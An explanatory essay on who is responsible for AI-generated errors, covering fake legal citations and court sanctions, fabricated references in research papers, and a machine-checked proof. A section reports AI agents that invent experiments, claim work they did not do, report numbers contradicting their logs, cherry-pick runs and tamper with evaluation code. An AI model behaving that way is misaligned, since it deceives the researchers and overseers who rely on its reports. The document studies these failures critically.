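Sincere trust in colleagues therefore cannot count as an inquiry into the law. Copeland's name was on the signature line, and he believed that the drafters had checked the citations. But he had not asked them, and he knew that nobody had checked the ones in his outline before he sent it. He also knew that the California bar had warned lawyers about inaccurate AI output.

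K&L Gates had a better argument. Its lawyers had not signed or filed the brief, and the firm blocked their access to AI tools unless they had special training. The firm said it had no reason to doubt citations from trusted co-counsel. Kreipke had defended himself in much the same way, saying he had accepted his collaborators' data in good faith.

Besides Rule 11, Wilner could rely on federal courts' power to penalise lawyers for conduct close to bad faith. This includes recklessness combined with something else, such as an improper purpose. He found that the lawyers at both firms had collectively been reckless and had improperly tried to influence his decision about State Farm's notes.

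I would accept K&L Gates's argument as a reason for a lighter penalty if the first brief had been the only problem. It is a poor excuse for the second brief, because Vahedy had personally assured Wilner that the problem was fixed. The firm's AI policy was also aimed at its own lawyers' use of AI and did not protect against AI-generated text from another firm.

A lawyer who doubts a colleague's citations can say so. Wilner contrasted Lacey's lawyers with a defence lawyer in a 2024 case who told the court she could not verify citations in a colleague's brief. The judge in that case declined to find bad faith.

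### Who paid

Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 reimbursed State Farm for the fees it had advanced to Wilner for dealing with the problem, and $5,000 went towards the insurer's legal costs. The firms were jointly liable, so State Farm could collect the full amount from either one. Wilner did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he thought their admissions of responsibility were full and sincere.

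Wilner also threw out the briefs and refused to help Lacey any further in getting State Farm's notes. She did not have to pay any of the money, and he said she was clearly not at fault, but she lost the chance to get documents that might have helped her case. The client is usually the person in the chain least able to check a citation.

Clients can lose much more. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes a trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer kept filing false citations after the other side had exposed them. The judge entered a default judgment against the client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. This gives lawyers a strong reason to be careful, but it is hard on a client who knew nothing about the citations.

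### Junior lawyers and their supervisors

Lacey's lawyers were colleagues at separate firms. Perhaps more often, a junior lawyer drafts a document and a supervisor in the same firm approves it. The supervisor, like the head of a laboratory, has the authority to ask how the work was done.

In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age discrimination case, a recently qualified lawyer used the AI system Grok for research and drafting and did not verify the results. She and her two supervisors had all taken a course on the ethics of using AI. After learning about the false citations in one memorandum, the firm limited AI use to one approved program. It then emerged that she had broken this policy and drafted at least ten filings that contained hallucinations.

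The judge removed all three lawyers from the case and ordered them to send the ruling to the judges in all their other pending cases. The firm had to audit itself and report back. The judge also thought the opposing lawyers should have pointed out the problem.

NYSBA describes a New York case, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, in which a junior lawyer copied large parts of an AI-generated brief and at first denied using AI. Her supervisor believed that the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, a legal database, and said that he did not know how to use AI. But he did not need to understand AI to look up a case. The court fined each lawyer $1,000 and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 in legal fees and expenses.

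Both courts held the supervisors at fault without finding that they knew about the hallucinations. New York's professional rules require supervisors and firms to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their lawyers behave ethically. This duty is a form of task responsibility, and it avoids the weakness of blaming only people who knew or suspected something.

Training and policies help only if somebody then opens the cited decisions. The lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and Brinsa reports that the firm had trained over 200 people and had written rules on using AI. The judge made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm, whereas in *Lacey* Wilner penalised the firms and spared the individuals. The difference is defensible because several lawyers at two firms had failed in *Lacey*, but it makes it hard for a firm to predict how much a good policy will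 protect it.

A lawyer can also assume that the AI tool provides a check that it doesn't. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa reports that State Farm's outside lawyers admitted to citing nonexistent authorities in eight court filings. The lawyer who used the AI platform mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, so the citations went through one fewer check than she thought.

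Even tools that search a legal database need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Newer versions may well be better, but a supervisor cannot assume that a citation is real just because it came from a specialised product.

### Local counsel at the end of the chain

A lawyer from another state often works with a local lawyer, known as local counsel, who may see a brief only shortly before the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware in which the judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

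In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, an Oregon judge ordered the out-of-state lawyer to pay 85% of the other side's legal fees of about $95,000, and local counsel to pay the remaining 15%, or roughly $14,000. The out-of-state lawyer also had to pay a separate penalty of $15,500.

Dividing the cost between lead and local counsel seems better to me than making local counsel either fully liable or not liable at all. A lawyer who has an hour to read a brief is less to blame than one who spent a week writing it. But an hour is enough to look up several citations, and local counsel can refuse to file the brief if any of them can't be found. If courts always excused lawyers who received a document late, lead counsel would have less reason to send it early.

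### A statement in someone else's name

Looking up a source does not help to check AI-written text that is supposed to be a person's own account. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report about a police officer investigating a serious assault. The officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells a court how a crime has affected someone. The officer asked for a version that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep.

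A sentencing judge would normally assume that such a statement contained the person's own words, and no legal database could show otherwise. To find out, someone would have had to compare the statement with the interview transcript or ask the mother, just as a colleague would have had to compare Stapel's files with the original questionnaires.

The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it refused to let the offender challenge a four-year sentence. The police removed the officer from frontline duty.

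| Case | Who produced the text | Who received it | What they assumed | Who objected | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | A senior lawyer, using three AI tools | Lawyers at a second firm, then the special master | Each firm thought the other had checked | The special master | Both firms; the client lost her request for documents |
| *Billups* | A junior lawyer, using Grok | Two supervisors | Presumably that she had verified her work | The court, which also criticised the opposing lawyers' silence | All three lawyers, whom the judge removed from the case |
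| *Cassata* | A junior lawyer, using an AI tool | Her supervisor | Presumably that her research was sound | The opposing side | Both lawyers and their firm |
| English assault case | A police officer, using Copilot | The sentencing court | Presumably that the words were the mother's own | The Court of Appeal | The officer, who lost frontline duties; the sentence stood |

### Opponents and judges as reviewers

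Opposing lawyers are well placed to catch a false citation because they don't share the author's assumptions and can win an argument by exposing the mistake. They raised the problem in *Cassata*, *Flycatcher*, and several other cases that NYSBA describes. A scientific collaboration rarely has anyone with such a strong motive to check.

However, this protection depends on the opponent reading the document before the judge acts on it. In *Lacey*, both sides submitted their briefs at the same time and neither could reply, so Wilner was effectively the only outside reviewer. He said he had come close to including the invented decisions in one of his own rulings.

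Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that AI hallucinations have also led judges into errors, and that Senator Chuck Grassley called out two of them for publishing faulty rulings. An error in a ruling is more dangerous than one in a brief because other people treat the ruling as law, and the losing side may have to pay for an appeal to correct it.

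Courts disagree about whether lawyers should have to disclose their use of AI. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that a court in Cherokee County, Georgia, now requires lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings. The order followed a murder case in which AI-drafted motions led to a prosecutor being barred from the state's Supreme Court. New York's court system does not require disclosure. Since June 2026, its judges have been able to adopt a model rule requiring lawyers who use AI to review their filings carefully and make sure they contain no fabricated material.

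New York's approach is better for documents that go to a judge. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. If nearly every brief carries a disclosure, the disclosure will not help a judge decide which citations to look up. Disclosure between colleagues is more useful. If Copeland had told Vahedy which citations came from AI tools, Vahedy would have had no reason to believe another lawyer had already read the cases.

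### How many cases are there?

The most widely used count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who maintains a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 in late November 2026, up from 1,455 in May.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. *Who Checks the Citations*, a paper from June 2026, found that the number of filings with hallucinated citations was still growing steadily, but Charlotin's figures are more recent.

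The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as Charlotin adds older cases to the database. Vaquill recorded a total of 2,184 on October 10, so Charlotin added 150 cases over the following six weeks or so. Only 117 cases in the database date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. Late additions could shrink the decline, but it would take many more to eliminate it.

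In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About a fifth of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction. Where there was a financial penalty or fee award, the median was $3,000.

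Counts of British cases depend heavily on the definition used. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 incidents across the UK since the first ones came to light, including suspected and disputed cases. People without lawyers account for 64% of Lee's entries.

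These totals leave out false citations that nobody noticed and many that lawyers corrected before a judge had to write about them. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the totals cannot give an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. This may be true of entirely invented decisions, which are easy to find once someone looks. A subtly wrong description of a real decision is harder to spot, because a quick search confirms that the case exists.

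The counts are also a poor guide to whether extra reviewers help. Charlotin's database records whether a lawyer or an unrepresented person relied on the false material, but not how many people read the document before it reached the court. It also leaves out filings in which a colleague looked up a citation, found nothing and deleted it.

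## What happens when AI systems produce research results?

The references in a scientific paper, like the citations in a legal brief, are easy to look up. Coauthors, referees and editors see them before publication, but each may assume that someone else has checked them.

In 2025, three to five expert reviewers read each paper that the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, later ran 4,841 of the accepted papers through a tool that flags references it can't find on the web or in academic databases. Its staff checked each flagged reference and concluded that 100 were probably hallucinated. These were in 53 papers, about 1% of the total, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

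Editors have made the same mistake. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial that a journal's own editors coauthored. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

### How common are invented references?

A failed search does not prove that a reference is invented. The source may be a thesis or a blog post that no database lists, or the software may have misread the page. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be found. He withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The software had read PDF files, where lost spaces turned valid identifiers into invalid ones, and it had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. İlter then took the references from the papers' source files and reviewed the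 doubtful ones individually. Only 13 of the 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, and the first audit had flagged none of them.

When invented references are this rare, even a good tool will mostly flag genuine references, as with checks on data files. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated.

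Tools also miss invented references that contain real parts. One of İlter's 13 had the correct identifier for a real paper but an invented author list and an altered title. Software that tests only whether the identifier works would pass it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. A small share matched nothing even before ChatGPT appeared, mostly because of ordinary errors, so they estimated the share of fabricated references from the increase since then, rather than judging each reference. If 1.0% of titles matched nothing before and 1.4% do now, for example, the estimate is 0.4%. This method handles a constant rate of errors well, but it would also count real references that some new problem has made harder to match.

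Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues did try to identify individual fabrications in biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they used AI to separate fabricated references from badly formatted ones. They found 4,046 over about three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Topaz's team probably found fewer partly because it examined only references with a PubMed identifier, which invented papers often lack. Practical Neurology notes that the team also did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. Its count is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total.

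| Audit | Papers | Result | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4,841 accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | 100 invented references in 53 papers | Staff judged them only "probable"; the tool may miss others |
| *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) | Over 17,000 from computational linguistics conferences, 2024–2025 | About 300 papers with invented references | A lower bound, since people checked only the suspicious ones |
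| Topaz's team | 2.5 million biomedical papers | One paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 | Leaves out references without a PubMed identifier |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million preprints and articles | About 147,000 invented references in 2025 | Assumes that ordinary errors stayed constant |
| İlter | 50 surveys of AI research | 13 of 9,012 references | A small sample; 11 of the 13 were in two papers |

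The two largest audits both found that invented references are increasing quickly. Neither proves that an AI system wrote each one, since paper mills, which sell fake articles, also make up references. But Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in papers whose wording suggested AI use.

They also measured how well people later in the chain caught the problem. About 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When journals later published biology preprints that contained invented references, 85% of those references were still in the published versions.

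Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected. He said most people assume someone is checking.

### The Hong Kong fertility paper

In October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published an article on 40 years of falling fertility in Hong Kong. Its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and its corresponding author was Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean of social sciences. Readers soon found that many of the references did not seem to exist. The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* reports about 24 questionable references.

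One of them listed Yip himself as a coauthor of an article on delayed marriage. The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* reports that nobody could find the article in the journal issue that the reference gave. Yip could catch this mistake without a database because he only had to read the list and recognise that he had not written the article.

The journal at first defended the paper, saying that its core conclusions were still valid despite "some mismatches and inaccuracies", according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The lawyers in *Lacey* had similarly argued that real decisions supported their points. The argument is somewhat better here, because a calculation from population data can be right even if the references are wrong. But readers also rely on references to learn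 what earlier studies found, and they had no way to check what the paper said about those studies.

Yip apologised on behalf of himself and the student. Ngo (2025) reports in *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* that Yip said the student had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them. Yip had learned of the problem only when the allegations spread online.

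The university announced on December 17 that its investigation had confirmed the AI-generated references. The journal had retracted the article two days earlier, and Yip stepped down as associate dean, RTHK (2025) reported. He also gave up research-related roles, the student faced disciplinary proceedings, and the university announced mandatory AI training for all its researchers, according to The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references*.

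The university did not suggest that Yip knew about the invented references. But like the supervisors in the legal cases, he could have looked up the references himself.

### When AI agents misreport their own experiments

AI agents can now run experiments on a computer and write the whole paper. Their false reports are harder to find than invented references, because a reader has to compare the paper with what the agent actually did.

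Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, made that comparison for 135 papers. They asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own research. The 15 proposals covered fields such as quantum computing and materials science and needed only computation. Nine agents attempted each one, with no time limit. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and detailed instructions that required every number to be traceable to a log.

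An AI judge then compared each paper with the agent's code and records, and 114 papers failed its integrity check. In 68, the agent claimed to have done work it had not done, and in 85, it reported numbers that contradicted its own records. No paper met all the conditions the scientists had set.

| Agent | Papers that claimed work not done | Papers with numbers that contradicted the records | Papers that failed the integrity check |
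|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

The failure rates cover more than fabrication, since a paper failed if it broke any one of the integrity rules. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also had the best record. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six, but OpenAI's agents still did best. The large gap between the best agents and the rest is therefore more reliable than the exact failure rates.

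One of Claude Fable 5's mistakes shows how a false claim can survive a check. The agent planned to test four methods at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included only one of the settings for those methods. It then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished, and gave it the same incomplete list. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The second program was not an independent check, because it could only detect unfinished runs that were on the first program's list.

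#### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out whether the agents had invented their unsupported numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 211 reported results from 18 of the papers by hand. They found no proper support for 53, but 47 of these were in the agent's files as values for something else. One paper reported a standard deviation as the error of the proposed method. Another gave a figure of 1.57 for the extra computing operations that a method needed, but the only match in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

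The other six numbers had no source in the files, but they were not necessarily fabricated. An agent may have calculated a number and not saved it.

This resembles the Kreipke case, where real images appeared with the wrong labels, and it makes searching the files for a number a poor test. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, such a search would have accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers. They built a better checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It also tries slightly different numbers to see whether they would match equally well by chance. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But more than half of the results it could not certify were fine too, so a failure to certify is only a reason for a person to check the result.

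Misreporting can also be selective, and a number chosen this way can mislead even though it can be traced to a real run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Stapel and his coauthors had done much the same when they repeated experiments until one worked.

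#### Invented experiments

Some AI agents invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system in which one agent wrote a paper and another reviewed it. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it matters, the writing agent often made them up. The paper's review score then improved. The developers told the writing agent, "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS", but it still tended to fabricate results unless they also gave it enough real ones.

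The reviewer had no access to the experiments, so it could not distinguish a real ablation study from an invented one. A human referee who sees only the manuscript has the same problem. In this system, asking for more evidence made the paper less honest. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of three agents in 13 areas of computer science, also found fabricated results. It identified the agents' main weakness as failing to carry out experiments and report them faithfully.

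Checks on the work help more than instructions do. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had succeeded. The false claims stopped only when the system required verification before accepting a task as finished.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from two projects. In each, a main agent delegated work to other agents and was told to double-check it. The researchers found five cases of subordinate agents inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agent caught all five, and the researchers found no such misreporting in the final papers. Two projects can't establish a general rate, but they show that an AI system can catch another's false report when it has access to the underlying work.

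### How does an agent differ from a human colleague?

An agent's work is often easier to inspect than a person's. Schön deleted his raw data, so his coauthors had to take his word for what he had measured. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace an agent's numbers months later without asking the agent, because Lee and colleagues had kept its files. Evaluating a paper with those files took about 28 minutes on average.

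However, some of the required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. An agent that can edit its own logs has sole control of the evidence, as Stapel did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which agents tampered with the code that evaluated them when they had the chance. It is therefore safer for separate software to record each run somewhere the agent can't change it.

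Someone who works with an AI agent can also demand every file without social risk, whereas Stapel's students would have risked their careers by demanding his. Rolin's moral objection to unfounded doubt does not obviously apply to software either.

Repeating the work is also easier, at least when it needs only a computer. A second agent can rerun the first one's code, or try to reproduce a published result from scratch. But *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) warns against reading too much into a failed replication, which may reflect the second agent's mistake instead of the first one's. Its agent, Faraday, failed to reproduce several results that the researchers were confident were sound.

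Some of the usual protections against fabrication are weaker with AI agents. The model of shared punishment assumes that scientists respond to losses such as the end of a career, but an agent has no career to lose. The threat of punishment can still influence the company or researcher who uses the agent, but only if they can find out what the agent did.

An agent can also produce plausible papers much faster than people can read them. Even Schön and his collaborators averaged one paper every eight days. The agents in Lee and colleagues' study took about 14 hours per paper, and a user can run many agents at once. If a few percent of such papers contain false results, there could soon be more errors than people available to look for them.

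An agent's explanation of its work is weak evidence. AI models often write out their reasoning, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite experiments showing that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. A convincing explanation from an agent, like Schön's answers to Batlogg, is therefore not an independent check.

Reassuringly, many agents, unlike Schön and Stapel, left evidence against them that was easy to find. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Anyone who opened the logs could see the mismatch, whereas Stapel gave his colleagues files he had altered to fit his story. Comparing a report with its records works well against this kind of falsehood, but would work less well against an agent that also changed the records.

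### A proof that computers can check

In mathematics, readers sometimes don't need to trust the originator of a result at all. In December 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules, such as rotations and stretches, that turn one vector into another. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. When a globe spins, for example, the line through its poles stays where it is. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors.

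Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how an internal Claude model found a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on November 14. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and on December 2 the company posted a five-page paper with a version written for the proof checker Lean.

Mathematicians had previously relied on one another to find mistakes. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of the opposite answer. Within days someone found a gap in it, and Cowen and Gallardo withdrew the paper. That check worked because specialists read the argument carefully and the pair were honest about the gap.

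A proof checker follows fixed rules instead. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that mathematicians usually leave out obvious steps, while the proof checker Lean requires every one. The program accepts a theorem only if each step follows from definitions, axioms (basic assumptions) and theorems that it has already accepted. The same rules apply whether a famous professor, a student or an AI model wrote the proof. Readers no longer need the trust in a colleague's character that Hardwig described.

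This check used to take a lot of work, because someone had to write out all the missing steps. Mathematicians expected the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but Claude finished it in 11 days.

#### What people still have to check

Lean can show that a formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

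A small difference in the wording of the formal statement could have made the result worthless. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. If the statement had allowed any Banach space, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of something mathematicians already knew.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check for this kind of mistake. The auditors expanded each definition and confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces. They also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the claim false, and Lean correctly rejected the altered version.

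To guard against a fault in the checking software, the auditors then rebuilt the proof on their own computer and ran it through three checkers, including one written in a different programming language from Lean's own. All three accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers could still share a mistake in the underlying theory or definitions, but that risk is much smaller than the risk of trusting one program or one person.

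The formal proof and the paper differ in places. For instance, they use different kinds of limit to construct the operator, and one estimate in the formal version has an extra factor of two. The formal proof is enough to be sure of the main theorem, but a reader who wants to be sure of each line in the paper must still read the paper.

A proof checker also can't show where an idea came from. The paper acknowledges that Claude had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related problem nine days before it found the proof. Lean would have accepted the same proof without that acknowledgement, so readers still depend on Anthropic's honesty about the idea's source.

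### Why data have no proof checker

A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, but a blood reading can't be checked from the file alone because it is a claim about something that happened outside the file. Lean could confirm that the statistician calculated the average of 200 readings correctly, even though thirty of them were invented.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) makes this point about AI agents. Software developers can test generated code quickly, but findings in much of empirical science have to be tested against nature, through experiments, controls and independent replications. Agents make analysis easier but not these tests, so they can produce many plausible findings that nobody has tested properly.

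| Claim | Strong check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| A program produced a result | Rerun the code and compare the logs | Whether someone chose the best of many runs |
| A blood sample had a certain protein level | The machine's own records, or a new test of the stored sample | Whether the sample came from the right patient |
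| A thousand people gave certain answers | The original forms, and calls to some of the respondents | Whether they answered truthfully |

Computational research is closer to mathematics than to a blood test, because another person or agent can often repeat all of it. A survey is at the other extreme, because asking the same people again may produce different answers even if the first ones were genuine. Only records made at the time can show that the survey took place.

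If an AI agent replaced the statistician in the blood study, the professor could rerun its analysis within minutes and get the same answer. But the agent would still have started from the technician's file, so the professor could not learn from its logs or a second run that thirty of the patients had never given blood.

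## Who should answer when the fabricator is a machine?

Investigators can usually close a misconduct case once they have found who fabricated the results. The Dutch committees could name Stapel, and Beasley's committee could name Schön, before either turned to the lesser failings of colleagues. When an AI system invents a number, there is no such person to name. American investigators must show that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. They cannot make that finding against software, and banning it from federal funding for five years would serve no purpose. Any blame has to fall on the people who used the system, received its output or built it.

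Suppose a regional health agency is deciding whether to pay nurses to visit patients who have just left hospital. An analyst gives an AI agent the records of 1,200 patients and asks for a six-page briefing. The agent writes that, after adjusting for age and severity of illness, the visits cut readmissions by 18%. Its logs show that the adjusted analysis crashed and that 18% was the unadjusted difference. The nurses had mostly visited younger and healthier patients, and the correct adjusted figure is 4%. One of the briefing's 12 references is to a trial that never took place.

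The analyst, a manager and the director all believe the 18% figure. The analyst tidies the wording and passes the briefing on without mentioning AI, the manager cuts it to one page, and the director spends $3 million on the visits.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this kind of difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed and could reasonably have known. He rejected placing all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have had no way of knowing what went wrong. He also rejected spreading it over the whole organisation, which would leave no individual to answer for anything.

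By this test, the director took the most consequential action but had the least chance of seeing the mistake. The analyst had the logs and never opened them. Beasley's committee judged Schön's coauthors in much the same way.

Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Many people write and sell each program, people treat bugs as inevitable, users blame the computer, and the companies that own the software disclaim liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. She wanted a clear standard of care for software makers and, in some cases, liability without proof of fault.

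The agency's staff could use most of these excuses. But "all AI systems make mistakes" is a poor defence for the analyst, because someone who expects mistakes has a reason to look for them.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Thompson assumed that a patient investigator could usually find somebody at fault. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody to hold responsible for what it does. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person could have known what it would do and controlled it. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither could have predicted. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

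Daniel Tigard disagrees in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), where he argues that people's various ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think there are four gaps with different remedies. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the outcome to the people it affects, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the harm.

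Matthias's argument is weaker for AI-written research than for a self-driving car. The analyst could not have predicted that the agent would report 18%, but could easily have predicted that it might misreport something. Most of the agents' papers in Lee and colleagues' study failed an integrity check. There is also time to open the logs before anyone acts on a briefing, while the passenger in a self-driving car may have only a second or two to react.

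A gap remains when people check properly and still miss the error. If the agent had also altered its logs, the analyst might have compared every figure and found nothing wrong. Nobody at the agency would then be to blame, just as nobody would have been if a freezer had failed in the blood study. Someone would still have to withdraw the briefing, tell the hospitals and reconsider the spending. The agency can make the director accountable for this in advance without pretending that the director was at fault.

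### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can end up protecting the system by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

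One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. She argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

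Whether the analyst is in a similar position depends mostly on the workload. If a proper check takes two hours and the manager sends eight AI-drafted briefings a day, checking them all would take 16 hours. The analyst's approval then means very little, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload. An analyst with one briefing and a free afternoon doesn't have that excuse. Copeland, the senior lawyer in *Lacey*, didn't have it either, because he chose the AI tools himself and could have looked up every case.

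### Rules for authors

Journals' rules assume that a machine cannot answer for anything. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, rules out AI tools as authors in its 2023 position statement *Authorship and AI tools* because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It also requires authors to disclose how they used such tools. COPE tightened its retraction guidelines in 2025, and Library Learning Space reports that journals should now retract work if accountability for it is uncertain or if they identify undisclosed use of AI.

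ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI and asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and why. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances."

ICMJE reasons that humans are responsible for a paper's accuracy because chatbots cannot be. This is true, but it does not settle which humans are responsible. A paper may have ten authors, and the people who built the chatbot could also be responsible.

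ICLR, a large machine learning conference, treats a substantial falsehood from an AI system as an ethics violation by the paper's authors. Even if an AI system produced an entire piece of research, the organisers "still require a human author for accountability." Without a duty to examine the work, this requirement would come close to choosing someone in advance to take the blame for the machine's errors. ICLR's rule is easier to defend because it also tells authors to verify whatever an AI system contributes.

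### Penalties for invented references

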